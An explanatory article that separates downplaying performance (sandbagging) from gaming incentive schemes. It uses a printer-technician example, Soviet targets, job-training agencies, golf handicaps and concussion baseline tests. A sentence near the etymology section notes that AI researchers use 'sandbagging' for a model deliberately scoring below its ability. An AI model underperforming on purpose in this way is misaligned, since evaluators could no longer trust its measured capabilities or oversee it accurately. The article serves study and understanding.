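# Downplaying performance under incentive schemes, and how it differs from manipulating the rules

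## What downplaying and rule manipulation are

Downplaying performance means deliberately showing or reporting less than one can do because a weak result brings a better outcome than a strong one. It happens under incentive schemes, which tie pay, targets, budgets or standing to recorded results. People who set up these schemes usually expect them to draw out more work, and they often do. But anyone who sees a good result also learns what the person can do, and may use that knowledge against them. A factory worker who beats the quota may find the quota raised. A golfer who plays well in small events loses the generous handicap that would have helped in a big one. This is usually called sandbagging in sport and, more recently, in other fields.

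Rule manipulation, commonly called gaming, is another response to the same kind of scheme. The person raises the recorded result, or qualifies for the reward, without delivering what the rule's designer wanted to reward. The designer has to consider both behaviours, partly because a remedy for downplaying can make rule manipulation more attractive.

### A technician with a target

Suppose a company employs a technician to repair office printers. She can finish 10 repairs in a day if she works steadily, and her target is 8. She earns a fixed bonus for each day her job log shows at least 8 repairs, plus a small payment for each repair above 8. Once a quarter, the company reviews the log and decides whether to change the target. Her pay has the same structure as a scheme that Bain, Miller and colleagues analyse in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, where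 a manager gets a fixed bonus for reaching a target and a further reward for exceeding it, and superiors set each new target taking past results into account.

Economists have standard names for the parts of this arrangement. The company is the *principal*, which sets the scheme and rewards or judges results. A planning ministry, a regulator or an examiner can fill the same role. The technician is the *agent*, whose results the principal measures and who knows more about her own ability than the principal does. The number of repairs in the log is the *measure*, the recorded quantity on which reward or judgment depends. *Effort* is how hard she works on a given day. Her *type* is her true ability or, nearly the same thing, how much effort and fatigue a given amount of work takes her. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) defines type exactly for a laboratory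 experiment. Any given output costs the less able worker twice as much as it costs the able one, so the output with the highest value net of that cost is 50 units for the less able worker and 100 for the able one.

The company can't see her type or her effort, only the number in a log. An entry of 8 could come from a technician who can do ten a day but is taking it easy, or from one who can do eight and is working as hard as she can.

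The technician downplays her performance when she stops after 8 repairs, or stretches out the eighth until it is time to go home. She gives up the small payments for a ninth and tenth repair, and in return the company keeps believing that 8 is about right. If she had logged 10 a day for a quarter, the company might well have made 10 the new target, and she would have had to do 25 per cent more work for the same bonus.

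**Rule manipulation.** The technician repairs 8 printers but opens two entries for four of them, one for the paper feed and one for the toner unit, so the log shows 12 repairs. The company pays her for four repairs above target, but its customers still have 8 working printers.

Splitting entries in this way may or may not break a written rule. Rule manipulation in general ranges from strict compliance with the letter of a rule to plain fraud. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives an example of compliance from the English health service, where the government had set a target that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister that, as a result, patients in many places could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) uses court and party records to study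 fraud by Soviet managers, who reported goods that did not exist. The practice was common enough to have its own name, *pripiski*, or "add-ons".

Some of the literature uses "gaming" in a wider sense. Bevan and Hood define it as "reactive subversion" of a target, and their list of gaming problems in the Soviet system includes managers who held output down to keep next year's target low. By that definition, the technician is gaming whether she stops at 8 or logs 12. The narrower sense is more useful for repairing a scheme, because her employer would look for missing work in the first case and padded entries in the second.

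### Other reasons for a weak result

Most weak results probably have causes other than downplaying. The simplest is lack of ability, as when the technician logs 8 because 8 is the most she can do. Ability includes knowing how to do the job. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a founding text of industrial engineering, Taylor (1911) complained that well-meaning workers often fell far short because they had picked up poor methods from the people around them.

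Bad luck can also lower a technician's output. Parts may arrive late, or three of the day's printers may be impossible to repair. Such luck should even out over a quarter, while a technician who is managing her target will repair 8 printers on good days and bad.

Saving effort for its own sake is harder to tell apart from downplaying, because both involve a person who could do more and chooses not to. Taylor distinguished the two in a 1903 paper, which he quotes at length in his later book. Workers of the time called deliberate slowness "soldiering". Taylor used "natural soldiering" for the ordinary inclination to take it easy, and "systematic soldiering" for slowness that men adopted after studying what would best serve their interests. He thought most systematic soldiering was meant to keep employers ignorant of how fast the work could go, which makes it downplaying. A technician who stops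 at 8 repairs because she prefers an easy afternoon to the small payment for a ninth is not trying to influence anyone's opinion of her, and she would stop at 8 even if the log were destroyed every evening.

Some schemes themselves lead people to hold back. If the company paid nothing for repairs beyond the eighth, a ninth would tire the technician and earn her nothing, which would be reason enough to stop. Bevan and Hood call the general pattern a threshold effect, in which a target pushes those below it to do better and gives those above it a reason to let their performance slip down to it. The log would show the same result as under downplaying, but the technician would not be stopping out of fear of a higher target.

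In practice the motives mix, since holding back to protect a target also saves effort. But Taylor reports a case that laziness cannot explain. Men whose piece rates (their pay per unit produced) had been cut several times would take pains to limit the output of the machines they ran, even when a large increase would have meant no more work for them. He attributes this to a habit formed under those cuts.

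Taylor also describes workers who were deliberately slow without hiding it from their employer. A twelve-year-old golf caddy explained to a newcomer that, because they were paid by the hour, the faster they went, the less they earned. The boy gained from the extra time itself. His employer could see what he was doing and, in Taylor's view, could easily stop it. Other workers deliberately held back because they believed, wrongly in Taylor's view, that higher output would put their fellow workers out of a job. Their aim was to spread the work around, regardless of what the employer came to think of their ability.

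Whether a shortfall counts as downplaying depends on the reason for it. Suppose the company promised never to raise the target, and the technician believed it. She would start logging more than 8 if she had been downplaying, but the promise would make no difference if she lacked the skill, had been unlucky or preferred her afternoons free. The principal, however, cannot see the shortfall. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, define the behaviour as restricting output relative to one's true capability, and they say the most obvious obstacle to finding it in real workplaces is that this capability is hard to observe.

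### Holding back the work, and hiding work already done

An agent can produce a weak record by doing less work or by reporting only part of it. The technician can do only 8 of the 10 repairs she is capable of and log 8, or she can do 10, log 8 and save the other two, perhaps to enter on a bad day. Both count as downplaying because both lead the company to underestimate what she can do.

Both downplaying and rule manipulation occur in golf. A handicap is an allowance of strokes, based on a player's past scores, that lets weaker players compete with stronger ones, so a player with a falsely high handicap starts with an advantage. National Club Golfer's glossary entry on the sandbagger says players can get one by turning in worse scores in competition or by lying to get a higher handicap to begin with. Golf Monthly's *What Is A Sandbagger In Golf?* describes players who deliberately waste shots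 in minor events or social rounds, and suggests that this has become easier now that the World Handicap System encourages players to submit cards whenever they play.

What the principal loses depends on whether the agent holds back work or does it and conceals it. When the technician stops at 8, two customers wait another day for a working printer. When she does 10 and logs 8, the customers have their printers and the company has only a wrong number, though it may plan staffing around it. Holding back work may also reduce the agent's skill, because she gets less practice than if she did the work and concealed it. In a laboratory task, Cardella and Depew found that people who had restricted their output in one period were less productive in the next, probably because they had practiced less.

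An agent can conceal work only if the principal depends on the agent's report. If the company counts repairs by asking customers, or if each printer sends a signal when it comes back into service, the technician can still hold back work but cannot hide repairs already made.

### How the idea developed

Workers knew about downplaying long before economists did. Americans called it soldiering, the English called it "hanging it out", and the Scots had their own word for it. Charness and colleagues say that the problem has been recognised since at least the 1930s, but Taylor had already described the mechanism in a 1903 paper. He wrote that employers settle on a maximum that each class of worker ought to earn in a day, and seldom press for faster work without a record proving that it is possible. Each worker therefore has an interest in preventing such a record. The older men teach this to the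 younger ones and put pressure on anyone tempted by a few weeks of high earnings.

Taylor was not impartial, because he was promoting a system of management that he said would cure the problem. His statement that most workers often did no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work rests on his own experience in industry, not on a survey. The studies that followed between the wars came from people with less of a stake in promoting a remedy. Mathewson (1931), in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*, gathered testimony from American workers who had no union telling them to keep their output down but did so for fear of a rate cut. At about the same time, researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, put a team of wiremen, solderers and inspectors in a separate room and watched them. As the podcast Talking About Organizations recounts in *Management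 & the Worker*, the men enforced among themselves an idea of a fair "day's work" that was below what management was asking for. This shows that the group restricted output, but it is weaker evidence of why, since such a norm could come from fear for the piece rate or from simple solidarity.

Planners in Soviet industry tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, so a director who exceeded the target by a large margin would be given a higher one. Bevan and Hood quote a remark recorded by the economist Alec Nove in 1958, that a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent but never 125. Directors still had to meet the target because, according to Harrison, falling a single percentage point short in a month lost them a bonus usually worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary. A director who could not meet it honestly might turn to *pripiski* (reporting output that did not exist)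 or "borrow" output from the following month.

This occasionally got out of control. At the end of the 1950s, the party secretary of Riazan province made ambitious promises about meat deliveries. Officials counted the same meat more than once as it passed between provinces and reported future deliveries as already made. The scandal broke in January 1961.

There is better evidence that Soviet managers falsified accounts than that they hid capacity. Harrison used summaries of 59 criminal cases, along with 88 complaints of false accounting that party investigators had upheld. Hiding capacity leaves no forged documents, and Western scholars learned much of what they knew about it from interviews with émigrés. Bain and colleagues analyzed the belief that Soviet managers understated their capacity, which they call "conventional wisdom".

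Agents subject to the *ratchet effect* hold back because they expect good results to bring higher targets or lower pay rates. The name comes from the planners' practice and refers to a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Economists developed formal models of the effect in the 1980s and have since applied them to regulated utilities, procurement, taxation and pollution control as well as factory work. In these models, able agents typically begin by imitating less able ones, an outcome known as *pooling*, because the principal cannot commit to ignoring what it learns.

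The verb "sandbag" dates from 1838, according to Merriam-Webster, and at first meant to shore something up with bags of sand. It later meant to hit someone with such a bag, and then to treat or coerce people roughly. By the middle of the twentieth century, poker players were using it to mean pretending a strong hand was weak so that others would raise the bet. The meaning then widened to misrepresenting one's abilities or intentions for advantage. The word fits any contest in which doing poorly early on brings an advantage later, such as a race in which a driver drops back in the first heat to get a better starting place in the second. In the 2020s, researchers who test AI models began using "sandbagging" to describe a model deliberately scoring below its ability.

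## Telling downplaying from rule manipulation

Suppose the technician, who can repair 10 printers a day, repairs only 8. She logs 8 repairs if she is downplaying her performance and 12 if she is padding the log. A manager who phoned the customers would soon discover the padding but not the downplaying, because she did complete the 8 repairs she logged.

The log of 8 understates what the technician can do by 2, while the log of 12 overstates what the company received by 4. A downplaying agent hides ability, while an agent who manipulates a rule hides what the recorded result is worth. An auditor can check for manipulation by comparing the log with the printers, but can't check for downplaying this way because nobody records the repairs a technician could have done and didn't.

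Padding the log benefits the technician at once, whereas stopping at 8 repairs benefits her only if the company leaves her target unchanged at the quarterly review. A technician who plans to resign on Friday has no reason to protect next quarter's target, but she may be more tempted to pad the log. Downplaying can also bring an immediate benefit. If the company asked new technicians how many repairs they could manage and set their targets accordingly, a low answer would get them an easy target from the start.

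Downplaying mainly attracts able agents. A technician whose best is 8 would lose her bonus by logging 7, whereas one who can do 10 has some ability to conceal, and one who can do 14 has more. Anyone who notices that the company counts entries rather than printers can pad the log. Padding probably appeals most to people who, like some Soviet directors, cannot reach the target honestly. Experience also makes it easier. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a book on American job-training programmes, point out that staff learn from their daily work which actions will change a measure, while the people who designed it are too far from that work to know.

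### Why agents can usually err in only one direction

A technician who can do 10 repairs can pretend her limit is 8, but one whose limit is 8 cannot do 10 while her manager watches. Economic models of hidden information usually let an agent claim to be any type. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) instead let the claims available to an agent depend on its true type, and asked when the *revelation principle* would still hold. Under this principle, whatever a principal can achieve through an elaborate procedure, it can also achieve by asking agents their type and setting rewards so that answering honestly is their best option.

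The principle still holds under what economists call the nested range condition. If a technician who can do 10 can pass for an 8, and an 8 can pass for a 6, then the first technician must also be able to pass for a 6. Unlimited downplaying satisfies this condition.

Suppose, however, that nobody can hold back more than 2 repairs without arousing suspicion. The company wants to give a day of paid training, which every technician would enjoy, to those who can do 8 or 6 repairs but not to those who can do 10. If it offers the day to anyone who does 8 or fewer, the technicians who can do 10 slow down to 8 and get it. If it offers the day only to those who do 6, the technicians who can do 8 slow down to 6, but those who can do 10 can't slow down that much, so the training goes to the right people. The company gets what it wants only by tolerating some downplaying. If downplaying were unlimited,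 the technicians who can do 10 would slow down to 6 as well, so the company may as well look for a scheme in which technicians do best by showing their full ability.

Such a scheme costs the company money. Suppose each repair takes effort that an able technician values at $6 and a less able one at $9, and the company wants 10 repairs from the able technician and 8 from the other. It must pay the less able technician at least $72. If it paid the able one only $60, which just covers her effort, she would do better to imitate her colleague and collect $72 for 8 repairs, which take effort she values at $48. To get 10 repairs from her, the company must pay her $84, which covers her effort plus the $24 she could have gained by imitating her colleague. The $24 is an *information rent*, the extra payoff an able agent must receive to reveal its ability.

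In this example, knowing that nobody could exaggerate would not save the company any of this money. A less able technician who claimed to be able would earn $84 for work that cost her $90, so she would not exaggerate even if she could.

A scheme is *incentive compatible* if every agent does best by reporting honestly, and *unidirectionally* so if it only has to deter lies in one direction. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) compare a principal whose agents can misreport their costs in either direction with one whose agents can only overstate them, which amounts to downplaying their ability. The best contract is the same for both principals in the standard case, where the value of the work to the principal does not depend on who does it and all agents have equally good alternatives elsewhere.

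The first exception arises when the principal wants less work from abler agents. Suppose the company wants only 5 routine repairs from its able technician, because it needs her on call for emergencies, and still wants 8 from her less able colleague. The able technician could gain $24 by imitating her colleague, so the company must pay her $54, which is $30 for her effort plus the $24 rent. The less able technician would then want to pass for able, since she would get $54 for work that costs her $45. Raising the less able technician's pay to prevent this would increase the able technician's gain from imitating her, so no pair of payments solves the problem. The plan works if a proficiency test prevents the less able technician from exaggerating her ability.

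The company gains from this only if it prefers 5 repairs to 8 from the able technician. Cutting her workload does not reduce her rent, which depends on what she could gain by imitating someone else. In the general version, Krähmer and Strausz build up the minimum rent in small steps of ability. Each step adds the agent's cost advantage over the next type down, calculated at the largest workload the principal sets for anyone at that level or below. Giving abler agents less work than those below them leaves that maximum unchanged.

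Ruling out exaggeration can also help the principal when abler agents have better offers elsewhere. One technician might overstate her ability so that the company pays more to keep her, while another might understate it to get easier terms. Economists call these *countervailing incentives*. In the version Krähmer and Strausz analyse, the principal always does strictly better when it can rule out exaggeration.

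They also consider agents who can exaggerate their ability but cannot downplay it. The principal then gets the work it would have chosen with full information and pays no rent, so in their basic model the whole rent comes from the possibility of downplaying. In the original example, the company would pay the able technician $60 for 10 repairs and the less able technician $72 for 8. The able technician could not imitate her colleague, and the colleague would lose $30 by claiming to be able.

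*On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) extends the comparison to several agents who compete. Each bidder in an auction knows privately what the object is worth to her and may pretend that it is worth less. Yoon proves that a seller whose bidders can only understate their values cannot expect more revenue than one whose bidders can misreport in either direction. Earlier results covered a single agent and did not carry over easily, because giving one bidder a better chance of getting the object lowers the others' chances. The proof assumes a finite number of possible values, drawn independently for each bidder, and Yoon leaves the continuous case to later work.

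A test that only catches exaggeration will therefore often not reduce the cost of getting able people to show what they can do. But these results assume that the principal keeps to the terms it announces. A company that revises its target every quarter gives the able technician a further reason to hold back. The results also assume that agents cannot inflate the measure. The technician fills in her own log, and her 12 is too high, an error that these models rule out.

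### How effort follows the measure

Rule manipulation needs a different model because here the company doesn't know what the recorded results are worth. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in 1991, and George Baker in 1992, developed the usual approach. An agent divides its effort among several tasks, each of which may add different amounts to the measure and to what the principal values. The principal sees and rewards only the measure, so the agent puts more effort into tasks that raise it and less into valuable work the measure doesn't capture.

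Heckman and colleagues give a simple version. For each task, let *m* be what a unit of effort adds to the measure and *v* what it adds to the principal's objective. An amount of effort *e* costs the agent ½*ce*², so each further unit is more tiring than the last. An agent who tries to get the highest measure, net of this cost, chooses *e* = *m*/*c*. The principal would prefer *e* = *v*/*c*. With invented numbers, the technician's day might look like this:

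| Task | *m* | *v* | *c* | Effort she chooses | Effort the company wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing printers | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| Splitting log entries | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 4 | 0 |
| Showing customers how to avoid paper jams | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |

Her log shows 12, and the company receives work worth 8. It would have received 9 if she had followed its preferences, since 2 units of advice at ½ each would have added 1.

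Heckman and colleagues divide such distortions into three kinds. A *marginal misallocation* involves work that has some value but that the measure weights wrongly, such as the neglected advice. *Accounting manipulation* raises the measure without producing anything or using up any resources. *Gaming* raises the measure and also wastes resources or does harm. Splitting entries is gaming if it takes up the technician's time and accounting manipulation if it takes none. The formula fails when splitting takes no time, because with *c* at zero she would add entries without limit. In practice she would presumably stop at the point where she thought someone might notice.

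Downplaying cannot occur in this model because the agent works for only one period, and Heckman and colleagues explicitly exclude the possibility that the principal will change the measure in response to what it observes. A technician in that position would never refuse a ninth repair if the pay was worth more to them than the effort.

There is reasonable evidence that effort follows what is measured. Heckman and colleagues describe Brian Jacob's study of Chicago's public schools, which introduced an accountability policy in 1996–97. Achievement in mathematics and reading rose sharply, but teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, where less was at stake, and placed more pupils in special education. A trial of team bonuses at Jobcentre Plus, a British public employment agency, affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures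 of quality.

It is harder to show that such a shift does damage. Critics of American job-training programmes complained that agencies enrolled the people most likely to find work, and some studies did find that managers preferred these applicants. But this preference would be a distortion only if the people enrolled gained less from the training than those turned away would have, and showing that takes separate evidence.

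### Training agencies that chose the date

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found manipulation in administrative records and estimated whether it did harm. They studied agencies that trained people under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme. An agency's most important measure was the share of its trainees who had a job on the day it formally graduated them. The agency could choose any day within 90 days after training ended, so it could graduate an employed trainee immediately and wait to graduate an unemployed one until she found work or the 90 days ran out.

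According to Heckman and colleagues' account of this research, the employment rate would have been 47.0 per cent if agencies had reported on the day training finished. By choosing the reporting date, agencies raised it by 11.3 percentage points, to 58.3 per cent.

At the end of each programme year, the agencies also had a choice to make about trainees who had finished but were still unemployed. Suppose an agency must reach a 60 per cent employment rate to win an award. It has graduated 100 people so far and has 10 unemployed trainees left to graduate.

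- If 70 of the 100 had jobs, it can graduate all 10 and still finish at about 64 per cent.
- If 63 had jobs, it can graduate only 5. That brings it to 63 out of 105, exactly 60 per cent, and it holds the other 5 over to the next year.
- If 55 had jobs, the award is already lost. The agency "takes a bath" by graduating all 10, which drops this year's rate to 50 per cent and gives it a cleaner start to the next.

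Courty and Marschke found the pattern this reasoning implies. Agencies delayed graduating unemployed trainees longer than employed ones, but less so in the last three months of the year. In those months, agencies graduated unemployed trainees sooner if their performance was far above or far below the standard. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for agencies at both extremes to do this.

Choosing a date need not use up resources, but the evidence suggests that it did here. Training raised earnings less at the agencies that did more of this timing, although a badly run agency might both train people poorly and be more prone to this timing. The evidence from the end of the year is somewhat harder to dismiss. Agencies were more likely to cut training short suddenly in June, the last month of the programme year, and people who received training in June gained less from it. Courty and Marschke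 conclude that agencies diverted time and effort from training to manage their results.

An agency that takes a bath deliberately makes its own result worse, as it might when downplaying, but it does not benefit from being thought weak. It has bad results that it must report at some point, and it reports them when they can do no further damage. A poor year would not have earned it a much easier standard either. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011) explain in *Setting the Standards* that the programme set its standard at the 25th percentile of all training centres nationwide and then adjusted it for local conditions, so a single agency's results would have had little influence. If each agency's own results had determined its next standard, the same bad year could have both cleared the bad results and earned the agency an easier standard.

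### Mixed cases

The manager of a company division earns a bonus in any year when profit reaches $10 million. Profit is $12 million this year, and she expects $9 million next year. If she delays recognizing $1 million of income until next year, she can report $11 million this year and $10 million next year, and collect the bonus both times. Heckman and colleagues classify this as accounting manipulation. They cite a 1985 study by Paul Healy, which found that managers with bonuses tied to annual income thresholds used their discretion over timing to smooth their pay between years.

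That seems right as long as the threshold stays fixed. The manager gains nothing by looking weaker in the good year and only needs to move the profit to another year. But if head office bases next year's threshold on this year's profit, the low report also protects her from a higher threshold, so the same bookkeeping entry is also downplaying. Paying the bonus on the two-year total would remove her reason to move income between those years, but not her reason to keep a very good year out of the record.

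A technician who saves repairs for a bad day does the same on a smaller scale. If she does 10 repairs on Monday and 6 on Tuesday but logs 8 each day, the total of 16 is correct, but Monday's entry conceals her ability and Tuesday's earns a bonus for work she didn't do that day.

A clear pattern in the records can have more than one explanation. Heckman and colleagues discuss research by Paul Oyer, who found that firms' sales varied more at the end of the fiscal year, when salespeople's bonuses were calculated, than in the middle. Salespeople may have changed only the dates on their reports, or they may have changed when they worked hard. Either could produce much the same sales figures.

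**A baseline distorted to exaggerate later change.** Suppose the printer company sends its technicians on a course and pays a bonus for any improvement afterwards. The technician can already do 10 repairs a day, but she does only 6 a day in the month before the course, giving up her daily bonus, and then 10 a day in the month after it. The company pays for an improvement of 4 repairs a day that never took place. By downplaying her ability before the course, she inflated the measured improvement, so the same act was both downplaying and rule manipulation. An auditor who checked only the month after the course would find 10 genuine repairs a day.

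Schemes that demand constant improvement create a similar temptation. The Workforce Investment Act, which replaced the earlier training programme in 2000, called for performance targets to rise each year. Heckman and colleagues list "demonstrating lower performance early on" among the harmful responses this system probably encouraged, but they infer this from the incentives and do not measure how often it happened.

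A low baseline can also arise without any manipulation. The new programme at first compared trainees' earnings before and after training. People's earnings tend to fall just before they enter a training programme, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Earnings would have partly recovered without the training, so the comparison makes a useless course look effective even though nobody has held anything back. An agency that deliberately enrolled people when their earnings were lowest would be manipulating the measure, but the trainees would have hidden nothing.

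In the American system for allocating livers from deceased donors, a patient's priority depends on a score calculated from laboratory results, with sicker patients scoring higher. Transplant centres must update the score every seven days for the most severely ill and at intervals of up to a year for others, but they can report changes earlier. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) describes earlier research which found that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and wait until the deadline to report those that lower it.

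Every laboratory result is genuine, but the delay preserves a priority that the patient no longer qualifies for. This is rule manipulation, because the score is supposed to measure need, not what the patient or the centre can do. It resembles downplaying in that the patient benefits from appearing weaker than he is. In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model of this case, agents can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. When withholding would benefit the agent, the principal's best policy is usually to ask for another test if the last result favoured the outcome the agent wants.

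### The disagreement over "gaming"

Bevan and Hood count the ratchet effect as a kind of gaming, as do others who use the word for any strategic response to a target. In their introduction, Heckman and colleagues use "gaming responses" as another name for all dysfunctional responses to incentives, but in their formal classification they limit gaming to actions that raise the measure at a cost. A technician who stops at 8 is not gaming in that narrower sense. In a separate chapter of the same book, Courty and colleagues treat the ratchet effect as a problem of how standards change over time.

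Using "gaming" for both behaviours has some merit, because the same target can provoke both, sometimes in the same person, and a designer who lists all the risks under one heading is less likely to forget one. But an inspector told to look for gaming will probably check only whether results are inflated, and could miss a workforce that is holding back a fifth of what it can do.

Correcting for one behaviour can also worsen errors about the other. Heckman and colleagues suggest that a principal can sometimes deal with padding that uses no resources by discounting reported results. If the printer company believed all its logs were 50 per cent too high, it would correctly treat a padded 12 as 8. But it would also treat the downplaying technician's 8 as little more than 5, when her true ability is 10.

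The choice of word also affects how people read research. Courty and Marschke's study is good evidence that agencies will time their reports to win awards. Someone who uses "gaming" in the broad sense might cite it as evidence that agencies hold back output for fear of higher standards, a claim Courty and Marschke did not test.

### Questions for sorting a case

- Does the recorded result match what the agent delivered? If the record is higher, suspect rule manipulation. If it is lower, the agent may be concealing work. If they match, the agent may still be holding back work.
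- Does the agent benefit because someone thinks it less able, or only because a bad result has moved to a period where it does no harm? Only the first is downplaying.
- Would the agent still do it if nobody could use the result to set a later target, rate or handicap? If so, fear of the ratchet effect is not the main reason.
- Is the reward for a level or for a change? If it is for a change, check the starting figure as well as the final one.
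- Who is doing it? If it is mostly the people with ability to spare, that points to downplaying. If it is mostly people just short of a threshold, that points to manipulation.

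## Finding where a scheme rewards a weak result

Schemes reward weak results unintentionally, usually through a rule outside the section on pay. The printer company's bonus clause pays more for more repairs, but the technician's reason to stop at 8 comes from a separate document that tells managers to review targets every quarter. To find such rules, a designer can list every later decision that anyone will base on each recorded result. If a stronger result would make one of those decisions worse for the agent, she has some reason to look weak. The strength of that reason depends on what she would give up by holding back.

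### Targets and pay rates reset from the agent's own results

A scheme can reward a weak result if a clause lets the employer "review" or "adjust" a target, quota or piece rate without saying what the new figure will be based on. After a worker has produced more for some weeks, someone in the office may notice the higher earnings, conclude that the job is easier than expected, and cut the rate or raise the quota.

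Mathewson heard about this from workers, and Charness and colleagues reprint two of their statements from his 1931 book. One came from an employee of a large American tyre plant, where pieceworkers in one department had raised their earnings to $12 a day. The company immediately cut the rate. The employee said the workers then knew that $7 a day was the most the company would pay for the job, so they were careful not to do more, although they could have done much more. A woman who had held many kinds of job said she had learned that the more her superiors found they could get out of her, the more they expected, and that her only protection was never to work at anything like full capacity.

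The tyre worker did not give the new rate, so the company's lost output cannot be calculated. A 42 per cent cut would have reduced earnings at the old pace to exactly $7, and nobody would have been holding back. The cut was presumably smaller. If it was a quarter, the old pace would have earned $9, and keeping to $7 would have meant making about 22 per cent fewer tyres than before.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) summarised what was almost certainly the same study. The investigator, who directed the chamber of commerce in Springfield, Ohio, had taken jobs in various lines of work to see for himself. He found people carefully slowing down, deliberately using inefficient methods, dawdling, and repeatedly going over the same piece of work. A passing foreman might mistake some of this for diligence. The study is good evidence of what workers believed and did, but it does not show what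 share of American workers behaved this way.

A promise not to cut rates may give workers little protection. Cardella and Depew list ways employers have gone back on such promises: putting new workers on the job at a lower rate, moving the old workers to new jobs with new rates, or reclassifying the job. A designer should therefore read the rules on transfers and job grades as well as those on pay. Trial periods need checking too. In a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer that Cardella and Depew describe, workers at a tree-planting firm planted less during a trial when low output could raise their later piece rate.

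To show a weak result under a plain piece rate, the worker usually has to produce less, because a finished piece earns her nothing until she hands it in. She can gain by underreporting only if she can store the piece and hand it in later. The technician can do this more easily, by saving repairs for a later day.

### Rewards for improvement and penalties for decline

Any rule that compares a later result with an earlier one gives the agent a reason to do badly on the earlier one. The words "baseline", "improvement" and "change since" are signs of such a rule. The technician who slowed down before her training course wanted to show a gain later. Athletes can do badly on a baseline concussion test for a different reason, which is to hide a later loss.

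Before the season, an athlete takes a computerised test of memory, processing speed and reaction time. The most widely used is ImPACT (Immediate Post-Concussion Assessment and Cognitive Testing). After a blow to the head he takes it again, and if his score has fallen, medical staff may keep him out of play. If he did badly on purpose the first time, his score may still match his baseline even when a concussion has slowed him down. Materia (2022), in *Does Cognitive Control Affect Successful “Sandbagging” of Concussion Symptoms?*, imagines a high-school footballer who must play the whole season to win a scholarship. He would try to lower his baseline without making his coaches suspicious. He would also risk a second concussion after the first went undetected.

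The most famous example is doubtful. In 2011 the quarterback Peyton Manning said he tried to do badly on the baseline concussion test, as the National Football League's website reported in *Manning admits underperforming on baseline concussion tests*. Two days later he said he had been joking, according to *Colts QB Manning says concussion-test remark made in jest*. Materia's thesis still treats the remark as a confession.

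Researchers have better evidence on whether people can fake a weak result undetected, because they can ask volunteers to try. In a 2012 study by Erdal, 75 college athletes tried to fail the test for a cash incentive, and only 11 per cent got past the validity checks, according to Houston Press. Later results were less reassuring. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection, Is More Difficult* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) compared uncoached fakers with coached ones. *Immediate Post-Concussion and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)* (Gaudet and Weyandt, 2017) reviewed four studies of this kind. *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators* (Raab, Peak and Knoderer, 2019) randomly assigned people to fake or to do their best.

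| Study | Who tried to do badly | Share the test's checks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Erdal | 75 college athletes | 89% |
| Schatz and Glatts | Volunteers without guidance | 60% |
| Schatz and Glatts | Volunteers with coaching | 75% |
| Gaudet and Weyandt | Volunteers in four studies | about 80% |
| Raab and colleagues | 40 volunteers | 50% |

Coaching oddly made people easier to catch in Schatz and Glatts's study. According to Materia's summary of Erdal's study, most of the athletes who escaped detection made natural errors, for instance by pressing the response key too fast and letting mistakes follow. Others made calculated errors, such as getting every fifth item wrong.

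The test's automatic checks look for very poor scores. One check described in *Experiences of Adversity and Validity of Baseline Concussion Testing* (2024) flags anybody who scores below 69 per cent on learning a list of words, so an athlete who could score 95 could deliberately score 70 without triggering it. Schatz and Glatts added indicators from within the same test, which raised detection to 95 per cent for uncoached fakers and 100 per cent for coached ones. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study in which a researcher named Higgins had 54 high-school athletes take the test once honestly and once while subtly faking. Her combined score from four subtests identified every faked attempt and correctly passed more than 90 per cent of the honest ones. But she apparently chose the subtests and the threshold after seeing these athletes' results, so the combined score would probably be less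 accurate for other athletes. These checks also depend on someone reviewing the results, and Materia cites a finding that only 55 per cent of athletic trainers examined baseline results for validity.

The share of real athletes who do this is much less certain. *Experiences of Adversity* found that the test flagged 435 of 6,495 young athletes in Ohio, or 6.7 per cent. If all of them were faking, and the checks caught between 50 and 89 per cent of fakers, the true share of fakers would be between 8 and 13 per cent. That is probably too high, because flags were also more common among athletes with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and among those who had been poor as teenagers, and the researchers could not tell deliberate poor results from genuine ones. It could be too low if athletes with a scholarship at stake fake more carefully than volunteers do.

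A supervised athlete who wants a weak result has to hold back on the memory and reaction tasks. On the symptom questionnaire, he can also report worse health than he has, because nobody can check whether he has a headache.

### Contests that favour the weak

Many contests give weaker competitors some help, or use earlier results to decide who plays whom. The rule to look for is one that lets a competitor get a better allowance, draw or prize by losing.

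In golf the allowance is the handicap. The World Handicap System bases it on the best 8 of a player's last 20 rounds, so a few bad rounds change it little, and a sandbagger has to keep good rounds out of the calculation. He can waste shots on purpose, which is holding back, or leave a good score unsubmitted, which is underreporting. He can also submit enough bad rounds to push the good ones out of the last 20.

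At the 2012 London Olympics, the format of the women's doubles in badminton gave some pairs a reason to lose. Each pair's position in its group determined its opponents in the knockout rounds. One of the two Chinese pairs had unexpectedly finished second in its group, so the other, which had already qualified, would meet it before the final if it won its last group match. It played to lose, serving into the net and hitting easy shots out, and its South Korean opponents did much the same. A second South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then tried to lose to each other. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs for not using their best efforts. Because an umpire kept score in front of a crowd, the pairs could neither underreport their results nor hide what they were doing, and the crowd booed them.

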